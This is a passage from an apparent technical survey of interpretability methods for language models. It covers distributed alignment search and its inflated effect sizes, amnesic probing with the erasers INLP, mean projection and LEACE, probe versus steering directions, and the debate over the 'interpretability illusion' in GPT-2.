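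The benchmark compares DAS with methods that learn which ready-made features to swap. These features can be single units, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation with a few items from a large learned dictionary. Whole-state patching is a baseline. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, later added random directions, as many as DAS uses at the same site. The scores below are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

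| What the experimenter swaps | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Selected units | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |
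| Random directions | 17 (28) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |

DAS had the best average for every variable and model in the benchmark except the carried 1 in Gemma-2-2B, where it scored 31% and selected units scored 33%. Mueller and colleagues point out that this lead is unsurprising, because only DAS uses the algorithm's answers to build its features. The lead shrinks when methods are compared at their best layer instead of by their average. For the answer letter, copying the whole activation at the best layer works every time, because that swap only has to reproduce the source's answer.

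The scores for addition may be weak because the models don't compute a carried 1, because they store it in a form that no rotation can isolate, or because the search failed. Letting DAS swap more dimensions doesn't necessarily help. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) ran Boundless DAS separately on two post-training checkpoints of a model to find the carried digit. Both searches selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 7. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer once in one checkpoint and eight times in the other. These scores are too low to support the claim that either checkpoint stores the carried digit there, let alone that both store it the same way.

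### When a part changes the output more than the whole

IIA counts successes, but an experimenter can also measure how far a swap moves the output. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, did this for 29 grammatical tasks in the Pythia family of language models. In one task, the base input is "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the source input is "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". Define

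z = log(probability of the source's word / probability of the base's word)

The score is the value of z after the swap minus its value before. All the methods swap a single direction and differ only in how they choose it.

In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, DAS scored 10.74, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of the source's word by about 46,000. A linear probe's direction scored 3.66, the difference between the two classes' average activations scored 3.17, and a random direction scored 0.03. Arora and colleagues also trained the methods on a control task with arbitrary labels, because DAS is flexible enough to make a model produce arbitrary answers. After they adjusted for this, the probe scored highest, at 4.24, and DAS scored 3.34.

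In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that DAS's unadjusted scores were typically two to three times those of whole-state patching at every model size. The released code had mixed up token positions in 19 of the 29 tasks, but DAS stayed ahead after they corrected this. The result is strange because DAS copies only part of the activation, yet it changes the output more than copying the whole activation does.

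Tanyel and Ayvaz show that a larger effect is not necessarily a sign of a better direction. DAS could have a larger effect than whole-state patching because it isolates the variable, while whole-state patching also copies other information that works against it. In that case, the larger effect would be a sign of a better direction.

Their argument works to first order, which means that it treats the change in z as proportional to the change in the activation. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the two activations, and let w be the gradient of z, which gives the change in z for a small change in each coordinate. Then:

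- whole-state patching changes z by w·Δ
- swapping direction d changes z by (w·d)(d·Δ)

If d1, d2 and so on are perpendicular directions that span the activation space, their separate effects add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have an effect larger than w·Δ only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

They give an example with two coordinates. Let Δ = (1, 0), so that the two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, and let w = (1, 1), so that the output depends equally on both. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1, and so does swapping the direction (1, 0), the one the variable uses. Swapping the direction halfway between Δ and w, d = (0.924, 0.383), has an effect of 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. Swapping the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207, and these two effects add up to 1.

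The swap along d has a larger effect because it moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate. Both inputs have the same value on that coordinate, so the movement comes from the tilt of d. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because swapping it as well would undo this movement. In this example, the direction with the larger effect is a worse match for the variable.

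The possible excess depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output reads. If all pairs share one such reading direction, then to first order

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45° this ratio is 1.21. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the end of the network in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the difference between two activations is then perpendicular to the direction that the output depends on, so swapping along a learned direction can have a much larger effect than swapping the whole activation.

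### What the training objective adds

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, until the probability is close to 1. Minimizing it can therefore tilt the direction DAS learns toward whatever moves the output further. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective.

They used 90 tasks and 14 pretrained models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first examined the output of the last layer at the final token. The rest of the computation depends only on that activation, so patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call this the total effect, T. They trained DAS with cross-entropy and, from the same random starting directions, with a squared error that is smallest when the swap changes z by exactly T.

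With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across models. With the squared error, the typical direction's effect was within about 3% of T. In one task, the model completes a movie review that ends "This movie is" with "great" or "terrible". For this task, cross-entropy DAS found a direction with an effect of 2.98 T in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, so swapping one direction out of 896 moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole review.

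The rival explanation, that whole-state patching copies opposing information, fared badly. Some of CausalGym's pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that changed only the number, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. (These pairs can't separate the number from other features of the plural form.)

Earlier in the network, one word at one layer carries only part of the information, so the right reference is the effect of patching the whole state at that site, not the total effect. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded this reference at 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models, usually by a modest amount. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz used each site's whole-state effect as the target for the squared error. Swapping along the difference between class averages, which involves no training on outputs,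 also produced effects close to those of whole-state patching.

In the movie review, whole-state patching of the word "cherished" at layer 10 moved the answer by about 0.1 T, while DAS moved it by 0.86 T. Nearly all of DAS's effect disappeared when the experimenters held the attention weights, which control how much information each token takes from the others, at their base-run values. The swap along the learned direction had made later layers attend more to that word. At some other sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no measurable effect, which raises the question of whether such swaps activate dormant pathways.

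The theory is less exact at these earlier sites. It predicts only part of the variation in the excess, and at 4,894 sites DAS exceeded the predicted maximum. But the comparison with whole-state patching doesn't rely on the theory, because the experimenters measured both effects directly.

Changing the objective doesn't guarantee the right direction either. In the formula above, swapping along the direction of the average change produces exactly the full effect, and so does swapping along the direction that the output depends on, even if the two are almost perpendicular. So an effect of the right size rules out inflation but doesn't identify the variable.

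The answers used for training also matter. Muratore and Mathis trained the same kind of swap in Gemma-2-2B on science questions, using as targets either the correct answers or the probabilities the model itself gave to the options. They tested both versions on 111 pairs in which the model got the source question wrong. If the swap transfers what the model has computed, the model should repeat that wrong answer after the swap. It did so in 72.1% of pairs after training on correct answers and in 85.9% after training on the model's own probabilities. Training on correct answers had made the learned part fit the task more closely and the model's own computation less closely. This could distort a comparison across fine-tuning, since the models before and after it will usually make different mistakes.

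### What to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect alongside the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Since a word may matter only in combination with another, they measure both the effect of whole-state patching alone and the effect it adds when one other part of the sentence is also patched, then use the larger value. The movie review shows how much difference this makes, with all effects given as multiples of T.

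| Site | Whole-state effect | DAS effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 |
| Last layer, final token | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 matters more than "sweet" at layer 8 according to DAS alone, but less according to whole-state patching. A ratio below 1 between a direction's effect and the whole state's effect doesn't count against the direction, because one direction may carry only part of what the site contributes.

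Without this reference, a comparison of two models can go wrong even if the experimenter does everything else properly. Suppose that DAS finds an effect of 2 T at the last layer of the original model and, after a new search, 3 T in the fine-tuned model. The variable may seem to have gained influence. But by the formula for the largest effect, an increase in the angle from 70.5° to 78.5° would be enough to produce this result, with T unchanged. (Tanyel and Ayvaz measured no instruction-tuned models, so it is unknown how much fine-tuning typically changes the angle.)

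Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only if the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce the source's own answer. When MIB tests the position of an answer, the correct output after the swap can be a letter that neither input would produce alone. Whole-state patching should then fail, and a good direction should beat it. To use it as a reference, an experimenter should include pairs that differ only in the variable under test.

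Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't remove the need for it. At about half of the sites where distributed alignment search (DAS) had an inflated effect, its IIA was also significantly higher than that of whole-state patching. At other sites, both methods got every pair right, so IIA could not reveal the inflation.

Random directions show what score a swap can get without finding anything. In MIB they score 33% for the position of the answer, probably because one of the three kinds of source input changes only the letters, so a swap with no effect passes on those inputs. A DAS score of 74% should therefore be compared with 33%, not zero. For effect sizes, random directions give a very low baseline. The effects of 896 perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole representation, so a random direction has on average 1/896 of it. Random directions also don't show what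 the search itself can produce. To measure that, an experimenter has to run DAS on arbitrary labels or on an untrained network.

Finally, the experimenter should test the direction on pairs not used in training, including pairs of a different kind. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) trained one-direction DAS on sentences in which a word such as "who" leaves a gap later in the sentence, as in "The man knows who the teacher liked". They tested it on new sentences with the same vocabulary and on sentences with different words and templates. DAS failed to generalize to the second set, while whole-state patching gave consistent results on both.

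Testing on new pairs of the same kind would not have revealed the inflated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on prompts held out from training, taken from RAVEL, a set of questions about cities and other entities. The effect of swapping along the learned direction still exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where this was possible with a single direction. Testing on held-out pairs detects a direction that fits only its training examples, but a tilted direction can inflate the effect on every example.

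## Removing a concept and measuring what the network can no longer do

Amnesic probing erases a concept from the activations, rather than swapping its value, and measures how the network's behavior changes. If a language model relies on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) to predict words, its predictions should get worse after it loses that information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and tried it on BERT.

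### From a probe to an edit

In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. Record the activations at one layer on many inputs, and label each input for the concept.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the label. If it does no better than always guessing the most common label, stop, because it has found nothing to remove.
3. Project the probe's direction out of the activations.
4. Let the later layers finish the forward pass from the edited activations.
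5. Compare the outputs with those of the unedited network.

The projection in step 3 is

h_new = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where w is the vector of the probe's weights and ‖w‖² is its squared length. If w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), then h·w = 10 and ‖w‖² = 25. The edit subtracts 0.4 × (3, 4) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose product with w is 0. Every edited activation now gets the same score from this probe.

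A new linear probe may still predict a concept better than chance after the first probe's direction is projected out. Suppose the concept raises two coordinates of an activation by 1 each on average, and the coordinates have independent noise with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its shift divided by its variance, so w = (1, 1/4). Projecting out w leaves a gap of 0.73 between the average activations with and without the concept. If the two classes are equally common and the noise is normally distributed, the best possible accuracy falls from 71% to 57%, where chance is 50%.

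### Three erasers

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), repeats the removal to deal with leftover information. It trains a probe, projects out its directions, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until a probe does little better than guessing the most common label. Each round removes one dimension for a yes-or-no concept and up to *k* dimensions for a concept with *k* values. In the example with two coordinates, a second round would remove everything that remained. INLP disables the probes it has trained, but a different probe might still recover the concept.

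Mean projection instead removes the direction between the class averages, which is (1, 1) in the example. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares it with INLP for removing gender from word representations. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the similarities between other words less. But a few extreme activations can shift a class average and therefore change the direction that is removed.

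*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The "if" part holds because, for the usual (convex) loss functions, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average activation. If that average is the same for every class, so is the probe's output there, and guessing that output every time does at least as well as the probe. Mean projection makes the averages equal, so it has this guarantee.

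The eraser LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also makes the averages equal, but with the smallest possible edit, measured by mean squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

h_new = h − [p·(h − μ) / p·Δ] Δ, where p = Σ⁻¹Δ

Here μ is the average activation, Δ is the difference between the class averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In the example, p points in the same direction as the best linear probe, so LEACE uses the probe's direction to measure how much to remove, then removes that amount along Δ. Its average squared edit in the example is 2.1, compared with 3.0 for mean projection.

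LEACE also leaves the overall average activation unchanged. The simple formula in step 3 instead sets the value on w to 0. If normal values lie between 8 and 12, this moves every activation far from what the later layers usually receive, whatever the concept.

| Eraser | What it removes | Guarantee | Dimensions removed for 18 part-of-speech tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Directions of successive probes | The trained probes fail | 360 after 20 rounds |
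| Mean projection | Differences between class averages | Every linear probe fails | At most 17 |
| LEACE | The same differences, with the smallest edit | Every linear probe fails | 17 |

The guarantees hold exactly for the activations from which the experimenter computes the averages, and approximately for new ones.

### What removal did to BERT

Elazar's group applied INLP to BERT's last layer and checked how often the model still predicted the right word. When the word was visible in the input, BERT was right 94% of the time before anything was removed. Removing 12 coarse part-of-speech tags lowered this to 62%, and removing named-entity labels lowered it to 83%. Removing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, although a probe could read that information with 85% accuracy against a baseline of 59%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated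 with the drop in BERT's accuracy after removal.

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT reduced its accuracy at predicting masked words far more for some parts of speech than for others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, the model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect such errors from a model that has lost information about which part of speech belongs in the gap.

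Any large edit might reduce accuracy, so amnesic probing includes two controls. The information control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If accuracy falls as much, the experiment provides no evidence that the concept matters. The selectivity control gives the network the correct labels for the concept as extra input and retrains the final layer. If accuracy doesn't recover, the edit must have removed something besides the concept.

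Coarse part of speech passed both controls, but syntactic relations, such as subject and object, did not. To erase those relations, INLP had to remove 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space, which left BERT with 7% accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions left it with 12%, and returning the labels restored accuracy only to 74%.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments with all three erasers. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent after removal, with the result for random directions in parentheses. Without removal, BERT's accuracy is 94.1%.

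| Eraser | Syntactic relations | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

INLP fails the information control for two of the three properties, because random removal does more damage. Mean projection and LEACE pass it for all three. With the labels returned, accuracy reaches about 97% for both of these erasers on every property, but only 87% for INLP on syntactic relations. (Recovery can exceed 94.1% because the control adds both information and training.)

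For coarse part of speech, INLP passes both controls, but it lowers BERT's accuracy by 21 points, whereas LEACE lowers it by 4. The controls can therefore show that a concept matters, but not how much. The original drop of 32 points was probably a large overestimate of the concept's effect.

The information control is also easier for mean projection and LEACE to pass than it looks, because it matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the edit. In the experiments with hidden words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after removal, which is 1 if their direction doesn't change. For syntactic relations, it was 0.89 with LEACE and 0.97 after removing the same number of random directions. A stricter control would use random edits as large as the real one.

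The choice of eraser can also change where in the network a concept seems to matter. The LEACE paper reports removing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, with the words visible. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Because INLP had removed 360 dimensions, its peak at layer 6 is hard to attribute to part of speech. Elazar et al. had also used INLP with the words visible, and found a peak at layer 11 after subtracting the effect of random removal. With the words hidden, their peak was at layer 3, so the layer where a concept seems to matter also depends on the kind of input.

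### What a drop supports, and what no drop supports

A drop that exceeds both controls is evidence that the behavior depends on the linearly readable information about the concept or on something correlated with it. These are hard to separate because a probe uses any feature that predicts its label. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes gave weight to other features even in a setup designed to favor learning only the concept. Equalizing class averages instead has the same problem. Nouns, for example, are rarer on average than conjunctions, so making their average activations equal also removes information about word frequency.

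The LEACE paper shows how large such damage can be. It erased part of speech at the input to every layer of several language models, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing, and compared LEACE with an older eraser, SAL. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, while random removal left it at 0.69. Both erasers prevent any linear probe from detecting part of speech, so the additional 1.5 bits with SAL probably reflect damage to other information.

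If performance doesn't drop, the network may still use the concept. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a backup, such as a second copy at another token or in another layer, may preserve the behavior. The network may also have finished using the information before the layer where the experimenter removed it. Phrase boundaries seemed useless in BERT's last layer, but when Elazar and colleagues masked the words and removed the boundaries from earlier layers, predictions got worse, most around layers 5 to 7.

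Later layers can also rebuild what an eraser removed. Elazar's group removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, and trained new probes on the layers above. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy. The later layers could have recovered the information from a non-linear trace, or from the special marker tokens, which the experimenters had not edited. Concept scrubbing guards against rebuilding by fitting an eraser to each layer in turn, after editing all the layers before it.

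Linear erasers can fail completely when a concept is encoded non-linearly. The "same relation?" network in an earlier section takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes whether they match. The matching pairs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), have an average of (0.5, 0.5), and so do the other pairs, (0, 1) and (1, 0). A linear probe can't do better than chance at telling whether the inputs match, and mean projection and LEACE would change nothing, yet the network's next layer computes the answer perfectly. The LEACE team conjectures that no practical eraser can prevent every non-linear model from recovering a concept without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

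### Removal compared with swapping

Removing a concept tests whether the network needs the information, so it can give a different result from swapping, which tests whether the value directs the output. Suppose a network outputs "is" unless the value on some direction is high enough to indicate a plural subject. Removing the information makes it output "is" every time. On a test where 95% of subjects are singular, accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points and the direction looks unimportant. Copying in the value from a sentence with a plural subject makes the network output "are", which shows that the direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

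Both interchange and removal can miss a direction's role when the network holds redundant copies of the same information, as in the earlier example of a network that follows the majority of three copies. But an interchange that produces the predicted output is still more specific evidence of a direction's role than a drop in performance after removal.

Removal is also harder to do well. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested edits on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the missing verb should be "locks". The edits targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the researchers checked them with separately trained probes. An edit is complete if these probes give the intended result, and selective if it leaves their readings of another property, here the number of "keys", unchanged.

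Removal should leave the probe split 50–50 between singular and plural. If the probe still assigns "singular" a probability of 80%, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A change from singular to plural should bring the probability of "plural" to 100%, so a probability of 80% means a completeness of 0.8. The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

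Canby and colleagues found that edits setting a concept to its opposite value were more complete and more reliable than removal in every layer, though no method was reliable in all layers. The more reliable edits also changed BERT's predictions more, so a weak effect may reflect a poor edit. They tested INLP and one other eraser but not mean projection or LEACE, which may do better. Their opposite-value edits used a probe to push the activation across the boundary between the classes, so they were not interchange interventions, which copy a value from a source input.

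### Readable information that does not move the output

Three studies from 2026 test whether the directions that probes find also influence behavior in modern language models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth direction in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into 16,384 features and ranked them all twice, once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe's direction and once by how much a small change in the feature would affect the choice between "True" and "False". The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features.

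Removing 16 features that ranked near the top of both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features did. The difference in flipped answers was smaller when the experimenters chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

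Projecting out the whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the direction did influence the output. But the experiment shows that the features most important to a probe's reading need not be the ones most important to the model's answer. Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a breakdown of 90 flips, 86 went from "True" to "False", and the proportion of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues studied mainly one model and one layer, so the percentages may not hold for others.

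Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tracked directions through training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each of eight checkpoints, Xun trained a probe to read the variable that determined the right answer in four kinds of task. From step 1,000 of 143,000 onward, every model's probe scored a random positive example higher than a random negative one at least 99% of the time.

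Xun then added the probe's direction to the activation at one site and measured the change in the logit of the right answer relative to its strongest competitor. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than expected from random directions of the same length. Four of the five exceptions occurred within the first 2,000 steps and moved the output away from the right answer. The fifth moved it toward the right answer, but that effect had disappeared by the next checkpoint. With 48 tests at this threshold, chance alone would produce about two exceptions.

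These results count against the assumption that a direction good for reading a concept is also good for changing it. They don't show that the models fail to use the information, for several reasons:

- Xun edited one site at a time, so other tokens or layers could have supplied the original value.
- Adding a vector is neither removal nor a swap. A fixed push may leave the difference between two inputs intact, and later layers may depend on that difference.
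- The test could miss small effects. The largest effect in any combination was 0.016, which is below the noise floor for the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033).
- The size of the push relative to normal activations changed during training. In the largest model, the typical component along the direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the normal size at first and less than half of it at the end.

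Xun tried other intervention strengths and found flat responses wherever the main effect was null, so it is less likely that the null effects came from interventions that were too weak. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models gave consistent results, but Xun considers it weak evidence. Other directions, trained interventions and edits at several sites remain untested.

The choice of direction may matter most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared reading a concept with steering, which means adding a direction to push the output toward the concept. They used instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families and a continuous range of directions:

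w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is again the difference between the class averages, Σ_W is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. As λ increases, the direction moves from that of a good probe, which adjusts for unrelated variation, toward that of Δ. In the earlier example with two coordinates, it moves from (1, 1/4) to (1, 1). The best probe gives the noisy second coordinate a quarter of the weight of the first, but a real change in the concept shifts both coordinates equally, so adding the probe's direction doesn't reproduce that change.

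To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to Δ, the difference between the averages, than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of Δ. Adding a probe's direction could therefore show no effect even when adding Δ has a clear one. But for sentiment, the best probe's direction steered about as well as Δ, so a probe's direction isn't always a poor choice for an intervention.

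## When a swap produces an effect the network does not normally produce

A swap along a direction can change the output just as an algorithm predicts, even if the network normally gets its answers in another way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units.

### Two parts that do nothing separately

The network takes a number x and outputs the same number:

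h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
y = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The value x reaches the output through h3. The unit h1 also holds x, but it is causally disconnected, so changing it would not affect the output. The unit h2 is dormant. It is 0 on every real input, so copying its value from another real input changes nothing, but setting it to any nonzero value would change the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

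| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base activation's projection onto it is 0.71 and the source activation's is 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The 2 added to h1 has no effect on the output, while the 2 added to h2 raises it by 4.

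The difference between the two inputs comes entirely from h1, and the effect on the output comes entirely from h2. The direction seems to meet Harding's conditions on information and use, because a probe could read x from it and swapping along it changes the output as predicted. However, the h1 component meets the information condition, and a separate component, h2, meets the use condition.

Removing the direction has the same problem. If the input is 5 and an experimenter projects this direction out, the hidden units become (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output falls to 0, so amnesic probing would make the direction look essential.

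### The same pattern in GPT-2

Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations in their MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of each layer that process every token separately. In GPT-2 small, an MLP expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden units and then maps these back to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the phenomenon in the task with Mary and John at the store. In Wang and colleagues' account, the heads that mark the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8 and record whether it came first or second. The heads that copy the other name are in layers 9 to 11. The MLP in layer 8 is between the two groups but seems to contribute little.

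The experimenters used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for the name's position in this MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the name that the swap should produce has the higher average logit.

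| What the experimenters swap | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Disconnected part of that direction | 0 | 13.9 |

One direction in the MLP moved the model almost halfway to the other name, although copying the whole MLP activation made it slightly more confident in its original answer. Without its disconnected part, the direction lost most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test. (Later layers together read every dimension of the residual stream, so here "connected" means readable by the three main heads that copy the name.)

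Further tests supported this reading of the MLP result:

- The two name orders differed much more along the disconnected part of the direction than along the connected part.
- The MLP's normal output barely distinguished the two orders in the way the name-copying heads respond to. After the swap it distinguished them strongly, with the sign reversed.
- When the experimenters searched an MLP with random weights, they found a direction with an even larger effect. The direction's existence therefore seems to depend on where the MLP sits and not on what it has learned.
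- With 100 directions instead of one, the effect was 62%. It fell to 17% when the experimenters split each direction into its two parts and swapped the parts as separate directions.

The residual-stream direction also fit plausibly into the mechanism. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the name-copying heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads already thought to write the position signal wrote differently to the residual-stream direction for the two name orders.

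Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The signal also enters the MLP's hidden units, so some disconnected direction there will usually correlate with it, and another direction will usually be able to write the same signal back to the residual stream.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They point out that even h3, the direction everyone accepts in the three-unit network, has a disconnected part. The output depends only on 2 × h2 + h3, so the connected part of any direction lies along (0, 2, 1). Since h3 is (0, 0, 1), its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and its disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of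 5, so a test that rejects directions for losing their effect in this way would reject h3.

This calculation leaves the connected part at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes the illusion, and the output is 5 again. The output is also 5 for the mixed direction, because its connected part points the same way. So h3 passes the rescaled test, but so does the direction that the example was built to expose. The three-unit network therefore can't show that the test detects the phenomenon, only that the phenomenon is possible.

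Their second argument doesn't depend on that test. The network's output can also be written as

y = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) + h3

On this description, the network holds three copies of x, two of which cancel. The swap along the mixed direction changes one copy, so the output goes from 1 − 1 + 1 on the base input to 5 − 1 + 1. Causal abstraction alone gives no reason to prefer the description in terms of h1 and h2. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the three-unit network and show in an appendix that a rotation makes the mixed direction look like the normal route.

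Real activations vary in many ways that have no effect once the next weights are applied, and Wu and colleagues see no reason why a faithful direction should avoid all of that variation. They agree that the pattern will be common in MLPs, but regard it as a fact about the geometry of representations.

They also find the evidence from language models weak. The swap in GPT-2's MLP produced the predicted name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find the variable. In their own replication, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 4% in the MLP's hidden units and about 70% in the residual stream. They add that a percentage reduction in logit difference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about 50%, although the model's answer hasn't changed.

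In Makelov and colleagues' second case, a swap made GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained a new direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that DAS can easily overfit a single pair, and that success on one pair is evidence only for a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer.

The objection is strong against the factual experiment but weaker against the name experiment, whose test sentences used new names, objects and places, and a new template. The model initially favored the right name by about 33 to 1, so a 46.7% reduction in the log odds is substantial, bringing the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Several heads share this task, so one component could matter without often flipping the answer. Still, a researcher who looked at IIA would not have claimed to find the variable in this MLP. IIA would not reveal the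 problem in the three-unit network, because the mixed direction scores 100%.

### What remains in dispute

Both groups locate the name's position in the residual stream and find little sign that the MLP contributes to it. They disagree about whether the MLP contains real variables that cancel out, and about how often such cases mislead researchers.

Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation the less likely explanation. Strong variables would have to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another, and even in MLPs with random weights. A rotation makes the direction look normal in the small network, but doing the same in a transformer would require mixing MLP units with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think that components should be treated as meaningful units because they do different kinds of work. They acknowledge that cancellation is possible, since researchers have found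 whole attention heads that oppose each other. Wu and colleagues would consider a well-supported case interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

The choice of description matters less than it seems to for claims about functional role. If two copies always cancel, no ordinary input changes one without the other. Under any description, the swap produces an effect at that place that the network doesn't produce by itself.

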